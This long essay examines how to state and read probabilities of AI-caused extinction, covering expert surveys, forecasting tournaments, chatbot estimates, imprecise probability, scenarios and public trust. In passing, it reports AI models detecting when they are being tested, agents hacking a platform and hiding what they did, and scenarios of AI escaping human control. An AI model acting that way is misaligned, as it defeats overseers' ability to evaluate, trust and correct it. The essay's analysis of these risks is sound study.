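The confidence intervals show only how uncertain each median is when so few people take part, but they are easy to misread as the range of opinion. Individual answers varied far more. Most of the AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. Among the superforecasters, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Two people in the same group could therefore disagree much more than the groups' medians did.

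The gap between the groups also looks larger as a ratio than as a difference. The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters', but only 2.6 percentage points higher. The ratio was much larger for earlier dates, at about 37 for extinction by 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and 200 for extinction by 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%).

The tournament also asked about extinction from any cause. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers' summary, gives median probabilities of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters by 2100. Quoting that 6% as the experts' estimate for AI alone would double the figure they gave.

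Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants were calmly weighing evidence, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on a question where no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

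A follow-up in spring 2023 involved 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they spent eight weeks reading and debating, and that the median sceptic put in 80 hours. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so neither median represents experts in general, but it is hard to attribute the remaining disagreement to a lack of time to talk.

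Superforecasters have the better record on short-range questions, but AI experts know more about AI. The tournament's own short-range questions didn't settle which group to believe, because the experts who did well on them were about as worried about the long run as those who did badly. A writer should therefore give both medians and name both groups. A blended figure of 1% or 2% would represent neither group's view and would hide the disagreement between them, which is the most important finding.

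### Why 241 chatbots say about 10%

Many people will ask a chatbot how likely AI is to cause human extinction. On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the main extinction question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers and averaged each model's answers over five attempts. The median of these averages was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%.

| | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 241 language models, 2026 |
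|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0–70% | 3.5–15.8% |

Averaging five attempts narrows the models' range a little, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Newer models agreed with one another even more closely than older models did.

The agreement among the 241 models is weaker evidence for a 10% risk than 241 independent estimates would be, because the models learned from much of the same writing, probably including the surveys described above. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the way companies train their models to behave. The prompt may also have affected the answers. Unlike the original survey question, it went on to describe four ways AI could cause a catastrophe and asked the model to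 choose one.

Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More expensive models tend to be more capable, so their higher estimates could be more accurate, but Kauk treats the link only as an association.

Kauk warns that AI systems may "convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". Someone who checks a researcher's 10% estimate with three different chatbots will probably get an answer near 10% from each, and may never learn that many researchers answer 1% or 50%. Human forecasters can also be exposed to this kind of repetition. The background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, and four of them were 5%.

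### A sentence and a chart

One sentence can give the centre, the spread and the tail of the 2023 survey:

A 2023 survey asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The middle answer was 5%, but about a quarter said roughly 20% or more, and one in twenty said at least 70%.

The "quarter" follows from the preprint, which reports that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. A longer article should add that the question had no deadline and that 15% of the people invited took part.

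A chart can show the disagreement better than a sentence can. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* draws one thin vertical bar for each person and sorts the bars from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic. A newspaper would need only a hundred bars, each representing 1% of the researchers, with its height showing their answer. The first few bars would have almost no height, the 50th would reach 5%, the 75th about 20%, and the 95th 70%. Labels on the 50th, 75th and 95th bars would let readers match them to the figures in the text.

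The vertical axis should run from 0 to 100% in equal steps. A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the probability by ten, would separate 0.1% from 1%, a difference that matters to specialists. But it cannot show 0%, and it makes 7% and 70% look closer than most readers would expect.

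## Exact-seeming figures and credibility

The mean answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 16.2%, is an exact summary of 1,321 replies. Presenting it as an estimate of the danger would be false precision, because nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 16.2% risk of catastrophe from a 15% one.

A speaker can give a number without false precision by using a round number, a range or a minimum. Someone who says "12.7%" implies that they have reason to reject 12% and 13%. "10%" is less exact, because people often use round numbers to avoid committing to an exact value, and listeners usually take them as approximate, according to *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*. A range such as "5 to 20%" shows how far off the speaker thinks the estimate might be. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" sets a minimum but no maximum, so it is consistent with believing either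 11% or 90%.

"More than 10%" is vaguer than "10%", but it probably sounds more frightening. An audience of 150 could be described as "more than 100 people" or "less than 200", but Teigen (2022) points out in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that the first phrase suggests a crowd and the second a shortfall.

### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Rounding a figure can remove false precision without making up for missing evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for evidence.

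Narayanan and Kapoor reject the reference classes proposed for human extinction from AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. They argue that these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to how often large ones occur. Physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to cause one. No comparable theory links AI research and government policy to extinction.

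The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such skill carries over to extinction, and they show that even a very long record could hide a serious fault. For example, two forecasters might know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

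If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only about 1% of her forecasts are too high. On each of those, the usual squared penalty grows by at most 0.0001 on average, and chance affects the scores far more. We would need about a trillion forecasts from each forecaster to be 95% sure that the first would score better. Under a logarithmic score, another common method, we would still need about a hundred million.

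Underestimating a risk can show up as soon as the event happens. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gave that event a 0% chance, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that other biases also push estimates up. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment within the AI safety community. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

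They object only to using the numbers in public policy, not to forecasting extinction as research. A government that bans companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, owes those companies an explanation, and a forecaster's 10% estimate of extinction risk doesn't provide one.

Shendruk made a blunter version of this case in September 2026, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". No data support the number, she argues, so the speaker is asking us to trust their reputation. She adds that combining many experts' numbers only produces another baseless one. That goes too far as a general rule, because averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person. Narayanan and Kapoor make the more careful point that averaging doesn't remove a bias everyone shares.

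Harford says that some predictions are small talk, others are bids for attention or reputation, and even an accurate one may not help anyone decide what to do. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether laptops and games consoles would meet it. Similarly, a government with a perfectly accurate p(doom) would still not know what to regulate.

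### What numbers add

In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends publishing the estimates. He says people at congressional hearings on AI already assume that the risk is big enough to matter, but rarely state how big they think it is. A published figure gives others something definite to disagree with. Karger concedes that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number without an explanation.

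One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports him. Lina Khan, who then chaired America's Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They cite this to show how differently people interpret the same number. But if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, listeners would not have guessed that she saw about a one-in-seven chance of doom. Their reply, that 15% is roughly a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, is also much clearer than it would have been without numbers.

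Another defence is that a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to give a number. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe but would cost 1% as much as the catastrophe. A government that weighs costs against expected benefits should adopt the precaution if the risk is above 1% and reject it if the risk is lower. Whatever the government decides, it acts as if the risk were either above or below 1%.

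This applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They oppose restricting AI development and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that restrictions would probably increase the risk, but that is also a forecast about AI catastrophe with no past cases to support it. Still, the fact that every decision implies a rough probability doesn't mean that anyone's guess is good enough to settle the decision. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but notes that analysts can ask experts for things other than probabilities.

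The most direct evidence for precision comes from forecasts about world politics. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a band, as if the forecaster had used a vaguer scale, and measured how much the squared error grew. With three bands, for example, every forecast above 67% became about 83%.

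| Scale | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two bands, as with "we judge that this will happen" | 31% | 562% |
| Three bands, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Seven equal bands | 2% | 40% |
| The seven bands recommended to American intelligence analysts in 2015 | 0.7% | 6% |

The superforecasters' median increase in error was 142% with two bands and 55% with three. A few questions inflate their averages, and their errors were small to begin with, so modest changes look large as percentages. The differences between their forecasts still carried real information, which vaguer language would have lost.

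The results are less clear for small probabilities, which matter most for extinction. In the lowest of the seven equal bands, from 0 to 14%, rounding to 7% made superforecasters' errors much larger. Across all forecasters, the average error grew by 3.4%, but the median change was a slight improvement. Most people's distinctions between, say, 3% and 8% may therefore mean little, even on questions they understand fairly well.

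Friedman and colleagues' findings don't justify decimals either. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five, and superforecasters were the group most likely to use single percentage points, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). People made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed. The study gives good reason to take the difference between 10% and 30% seriously when a skilled forecaster predicts political events a few months away. No one has tested whether the same difference is meaningful in a forecast of extinction decades away.

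### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Forecasters can test their predictions of AI progress, though not their estimates of extinction. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two tests. They expected the best model to get 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the result was 67.5%, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports.

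The decimal in "12.7%" did not show how wrong the forecast might be. The forecasters had also given a range of likely scores, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the results fell far out in the tail of their predictions. A range can therefore mislead as badly as a single figure when forecasters are overconfident.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced a similar record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

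| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance happens about one time in 43, so the olympiad result alone doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, although one mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain them all. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually captured. So a general tendency to expect slow technological progress doesn't explain their mistakes about AI.

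Forecasters were still underestimating AI in 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Most of the progress that the panel expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks of the survey opening.

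This record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasting skill, but it weakens their claim that anyone who gives any weight to estimates of extinction risk from AI should prefer the forecasting experts' estimates to the AI experts'. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave, on average, more than twice as much probability as the forecasting experts to the AI results that occurred. Across all 38 questions with known answers, though, the two groups were about equally accurate.

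The record also does not show that low estimates of extinction risk must be too low. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but AI could also speed up safety research, and a system's mathematics medal is weak evidence of whether it would try to take control.

Another approach is to forecast smaller disasters as well as large ones. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems predict harms ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage up to the death of a tenth of humanity. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller harms. The systems put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

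It is hard to estimate the risk of large harms from AI using data on small ones. Researchers can extrapolate from ordinary terrorist attacks to rare, very deadly ones, but titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths for a reliable trend. Any trend would also describe today's AI rather than the future systems that people fear.

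### Trust after ranges and hedges

Researchers may fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit how uncertain their estimates are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested whether this happens, four online with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

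In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or were told in words that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement.

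In van der Bles and colleagues' combined analysis of the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a very small effect, and did not detectably change trust in the people who produced it. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because people had just learned that it might be wrong.

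On the BBC website, readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and some also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem less certain but not less trustworthy. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't significantly change how certain or trustworthy the figure seemed, and in the online experiments "around" didn't make a number seem more uncertain. An AI researcher who says "around 10%" may therefore wrongly assume that listeners have understood the figure is rough.

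Most later evidence supports the same conclusion. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10–34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Adding a sentence that said the number was uncertain lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12.

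A second study, with 2,309 British people, included a forecast of about 591 Covid deaths a day in the coming week. Giving a range of 371 to 1,081 didn't significantly reduce trust in the forecast or the forecasters. Admitting uncertainty didn't increase trust in any of Kerr and colleagues' own tests, and they cite an experiment by other researchers in which a range for future Covid deaths reduced trust in scientists.

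These results are encouraging for someone who wants to say "5 to 20%", since the range for hospital care was proportionally nearly as wide. But the Covid ranges came from data and models, whereas a range for AI extinction comes from judgement, and its ends can be falsely precise too. Kerr and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number from doubts about the evidence behind it, and tested only the first. The main doubt about p(doom) concerns the evidence, as when Geoffrey Hinton calls such estimates wild guesses. We can't learn from these experiments how much that admission would reduce trust.

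### Do exact figures make a speaker seem competent?

People often treat exactness as a sign of knowledge. *Numerical Feedback Roundness Affects the Choice of the Self vs. Others* cites research in which negotiators who named precise sums seemed better informed and got counteroffers closer to what they asked for. According to *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, people are also more likely to follow an adviser who gives precise figures, but the paper cites evidence that round numbers are easier to process and more likeable.

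The advantage can disappear when the number describes a risk. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (2011), Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues asked 3,422 American adults to imagine using a website that calculated their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The website gave either 2% or a nearby figure with one to three decimal places, such as 2.133%. The share who found the estimate highly believable was 7–10 percentage points larger for the whole number than for the figures with decimals. People also remembered the whole number better. Extra decimals made the risk feel slightly larger.

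People probably find a figure less credible when it is more exact than they think anyone could know. Teigen describes a "congruence principle" that a statement should be only as precise as its subject allows. By this principle, a researcher who put the risk of extinction at 12.7% would seem less credible than one who said 10%. This example is an extrapolation, because neither the negotiation research nor the kidney cancer study tested forecasts of extinction.

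There is less evidence on what happens when a figure proves wrong. Teigen's review indicates that confidence makes speakers more credible at first but hurts their credibility once listeners learn they were inaccurate. Listeners can't learn that an extinction forecast was inaccurate, so a speaker can keep the credibility that a confident figure brings without having earned it.

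## What to say when no probability can be defended

A speaker who doesn't want unearned credibility can refuse to give a figure, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he said the chance of AI wiping out humanity was somewhere between 0 and 100%. His answer was honest but gave listeners nothing to act on. Economists, statisticians and climate scientists have found more informative ways to express the same kind of doubt.

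### Risk, uncertainty and two urns

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where people can calculate or measure the odds, and "uncertainty" for those where they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the breakages as a cost of production. Someone launching an entirely new kind of business has no similar cases to count. Knight accepted that such people still form estimates and act on them, but he thought those estimates had a much weaker basis.

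Daniel Ellsberg showed in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You choose a colour and an urn, draw one ball, and win $100 if it matches your colour. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer the first urn either way.

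No single probability can explain that preference. If you would rather bet on red from the first urn, your probability of drawing red from the second urn must be below 50%. If you would also rather bet on black from the first urn, your probability of drawing black from the second must be below 50%, which means your probability of drawing red from it must be above 50%.

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, regard this as a mistake. You have no reason to expect more red balls than black, so you should give each color a 50% probability of being drawn. Someone who disagrees can lose money. A ticket on red and a ticket on black, both for the same draw from the second urn, always pay $100 between them. If you dislike the unknown mixture enough to sell each ticket for $40, you will exchange a certain $100 for $80. Defenders of the preference reply that you would notice the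 pair was safe and refuse to sell both. They think it is reasonable to care how much information supports a 50% probability.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes extended the idea to public policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They define uncertainty as deep when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. Other writers include cases where nobody can list all the possible outcomes. Ellsberg's second urn is simpler, since everyone knows the ball will be red or black.

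### Whether AI catastrophe fits the definition

AI catastrophe meets all three of Lempert and his colleagues' conditions. Researchers have not agreed on a model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list what researchers still need to settle before they can model the risk rigorously. Forecasters have not agreed on probabilities either. After eight weeks of debate, one group put the probability at 20% and another at 0.12%. People also disagree about how much worse extinction would be than a disaster with survivors.

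Disagreement between people doesn't show that any one of them lacks a probability. On Bruno de Finetti's definition, anyone who can name a fair price for a bet has one. A Bayesian can add that every decision about AI implies a rough probability anyway.

The best reply is that the probability exists but may be too unstable to guide anyone. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe and would cost 5% as much as the catastrophe. By expected value, Carlsmith should support it when his estimate is 10% and oppose it when his estimate is 1%. If the precaution cost only 0.5% as much, he should support it at either estimate. An unstable estimate can therefore settle a decision only if its whole range favors the same choice.

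### A range of probabilities

The statistician Peter Walley built a theory around this idea in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). De Finetti asked for one price at which you would either buy or sell a bet, but Walley allowed a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling. You might pay up to £1 for a ticket worth £100 if AI causes extinction, sell one only for £10 or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Your probability is then the whole range from 1% to 10%.

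A speaker could say, "I put the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036 between 1% and 10%, and I have no good reason to prefer one number in that range to another."

This also makes sense of the choices people make with Ellsberg's urns. If your probabilities of drawing red and of drawing black from the second urn each range from 0 to 100%, you can judge each bet by its worst case and prefer the first urn whether you bet on red or black, without contradiction.

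The main weakness of a range is that its ends need defending too. A speaker who keeps widening it to be safe will end up at 0 to 100%, like Hinton. Listeners may also take the midpoint as the best guess, which the speaker has declined to give. Nor does the range settle whether to adopt the precaution that costs 5%. A government that always assumed the worst case would adopt it, but then every policy would depend on the most pessimistic number anyone could defend.

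### Confidence based on evidence and agreement

Besides its likelihood words, the IPCC has a scale for how well founded a finding is. Under its guidance, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings, without a formula, into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The confidence level isn't a probability, so scientists can have high confidence that something is unlikely.

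A writer applying the scale to AI might say, "We have low confidence in any estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree."

Readers could easily mistake "low confidence" for "low chance". A panel could accurately report low confidence that AI would kill everyone, which sounds reassuring, or low confidence that it wouldn't, which sounds alarming. The IPCC's guidance makes this mistake less likely by asking authors to reserve low-confidence findings for matters of major concern and to explain why they include them. A confidence rating also depends on who counts as an expert.

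### Scenarios without probabilities

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how capable AI might be in 2030 using four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has a precedent. The stalling scenario resembles passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, and the accelerating one resembles DNA sequencing, where new methods made improvement speed up. The report calls all four scenarios plausible but doesn't give probabilities for them.

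The scenarios describe what AI systems might be able to do, but a speaker could describe danger in the same way: "In one plausible future, AI systems run month-long projects and hide what they are doing from the people in charge. In another, progress stalls and people catch the systems' mistakes."

Listeners who hear several scenarios described as "plausible" may assume they are equally likely, or remember only the most vivid one. The word "plausible" also expresses a probability, but it has no agreed meaning and could cover both a 2% chance and a 60% chance.

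Scenarios are more useful when someone works out what each would involve. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the American government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Analysts can estimate what a particular attack would cost without knowing how likely it is. Because insurance requires survivors, this works better for a failed power grid than for extinction.

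### Policies that hold up across scenarios

A government can ask which policy would do tolerably well in all possible futures, rather than which future is most likely. Lempert and his colleagues use computers to test policies against a very large number of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends a similar approach to AI and compares it with military planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

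An invented example illustrates the method. Suppose that AI turns out to be either easy or hard to control, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units. Safety tests would lose 5 units and prevent three-quarters of catastrophes. A ban would lose 40 units of benefits and prevent them all.

| Policy | Loss if control is easy | Loss if control is hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0 | 100 | 70 |
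| Safety tests | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. Safety tests have the smallest maximum regret, so the method selects them without requiring an estimate of how likely AI is to be hard to control.

But the table still contains a hidden probability, because it assumes that tests prevent three-quarters of catastrophes. The answer also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the loss were 1,000 units instead of 100, the largest regret would be 960 for no limits, 215 for tests and 40 for a ban, so minimizing the largest regret would mean choosing the ban.

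A speaker using the method might say, "We don't know how likely AI is to escape control, but independent safety tests are worth having whether it is easy or hard to control." Someone who thinks extinction is incomparably bad will reply that tests aren't enough, and someone who thinks extinction is impossible will object to paying for them.

### Saying what would change the assessment

A speaker who can't defend a probability may still know what would make them more or less worried. They could say, "I don't know how likely AI is to escape human control. I would worry much more if it could finish, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and less if testers could reliably tell when a model was hiding its abilities."

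The first of these signs comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which suggests it as a trigger for governments to reconsider how soon very capable AI will arrive. Another is AI automating more than half of AI research. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend using several early signs together, each closely linked to the long-run danger but only weakly linked to the others, so that every sign adds new information.

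Finding such signs takes work. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on AI risk and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

This approach commits the speaker to something others can check, but it fails if the danger arrives without the expected sign. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become better at telling when someone is testing them, which means dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until a model is in use. A speaker can also explain a sign away once it appears.

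### How the International AI Safety Report words its doubts

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, put the probability of catastrophe at 20% on Australian television in 2023, but the chapter on humans losing control of AI contains no comparable estimate.

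Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They write that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention. They trace the disagreement to three questions: what future AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy it. Listing these questions helps readers more than saying only that experts disagree, because it shows them what the disagreement is about.

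Bengio and colleagues also specify what evidence is missing. They say researchers lack detailed accounts of how control could be lost, and don't know what level of ability should trigger compulsory safeguards or whether the worrying behaviour of today's models would grow into a loss of control. They call the result an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful policies, while those that wait may leave people unprotected.

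They do report probabilities for whether AI progress might soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two, with a median of 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. For loss of control, though, they refer only to "some" and "others", which could describe a field split evenly or one with a handful of dissenters. Readers would have learned more from the spread of answers in an expert survey, with a warning about the survey's flaws.

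Wording without probabilities can also go out of date. The evidence in the 2026 report ends before December 2025, when researchers had seen early forms of these behaviours only in certain laboratory tests. In July 2026, AI agents hacked the Hugging Face platform. *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) describes a United Nations scientific panel's brief on the incident. According to the brief, current agents can adopt dangerous aims of their own during a harmless-looking task and try to hide what they did.

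### Forecasting smaller disasters

Another response is to add forecasts of smaller harms that people could survive and count. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Tim Harford has described, does this. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it on 11 September 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses forecasts from four leading AI models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each week, the models search the web, read sources, and submit probabilities with short explanations. AIRO publishes the median of the four forecasts.

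In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the models forecast total harm from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics, and misaligned AI, at several levels of severity. They also forecast catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares their forecasts of 10 September with those of the institute's human experts, who answered a similar question in May and June.

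| Period | AI models: catastrophe caused by AI | Human experts: catastrophe caused by AI | AI models: catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

Individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford's column gives less than 5% for that year, perhaps because a weekly update had lowered the figure.

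The Forecasting Research Institute's human panel has estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. If such an event happens, experts think there is an even chance that it will come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035, a forecast that people can check within a decade.

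Readers also need to know what kinds of harm would qualify. Each project equates a number of deaths with a sum of money, and the amount per death differs enormously. AIRO equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. The human panel's thresholds work out to $2 billion per death, so an expensive computer failure that killed nobody would count as a major disaster. In another exercise, experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody reduced them. MIT Sloan reports that this exercise defined "catastrophe" as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Those thresholds work out to $100,000 per death.

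Smaller disasters may still reveal little about extinction. The panel's experts most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, rather than from AI escaping human control.

It is also unclear how far to trust AI models on the larger questions. They now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill fades on unusual ones. Like the 241 chatbots, the four models may share the same errors.

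### How people take "we do not know"

Psychologists call the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's experiment ambiguity aversion. *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2018) found that it is far from general. The study's more than 500 participants avoided unknown odds when they had a moderate chance of winning money. When they could lose money, or when the chances were small, they were indifferent to unknown odds or even preferred them. Extinction is a loss, and many people think it unlikely, so hearing "we don't know" may not make them more cautious than hearing "5%".

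Experts seem to lose more credibility by disagreeing publicly than by being vague. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson reported that people preferred two sources who agreed on something vague to two who made precise but conflicting claims, and found the conflicting sources less credible. A panel that jointly says "1 to 20%" may therefore seem more credible than two scientists who say 1% and 20% on the same programme. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that disagreement among experts tended to hurt their credibility, but ranges and similar technical expressions of uncertainty usually did not.

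*Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement* (Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues, 2017) found that Americans with less education and weaker number skills were more inclined to attribute expert disagreement to incompetence, while others more often attributed it to the world being complicated and unpredictable. Explaining why experts disagree, as the International AI Safety Report does, might make the second interpretation more common, though nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

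Admitting doubt can also help people who want to delay action. In 1969, when the evidence that smoking causes cancer was already strong, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". In 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz advised American Republicans to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the tactic across several industries in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010).

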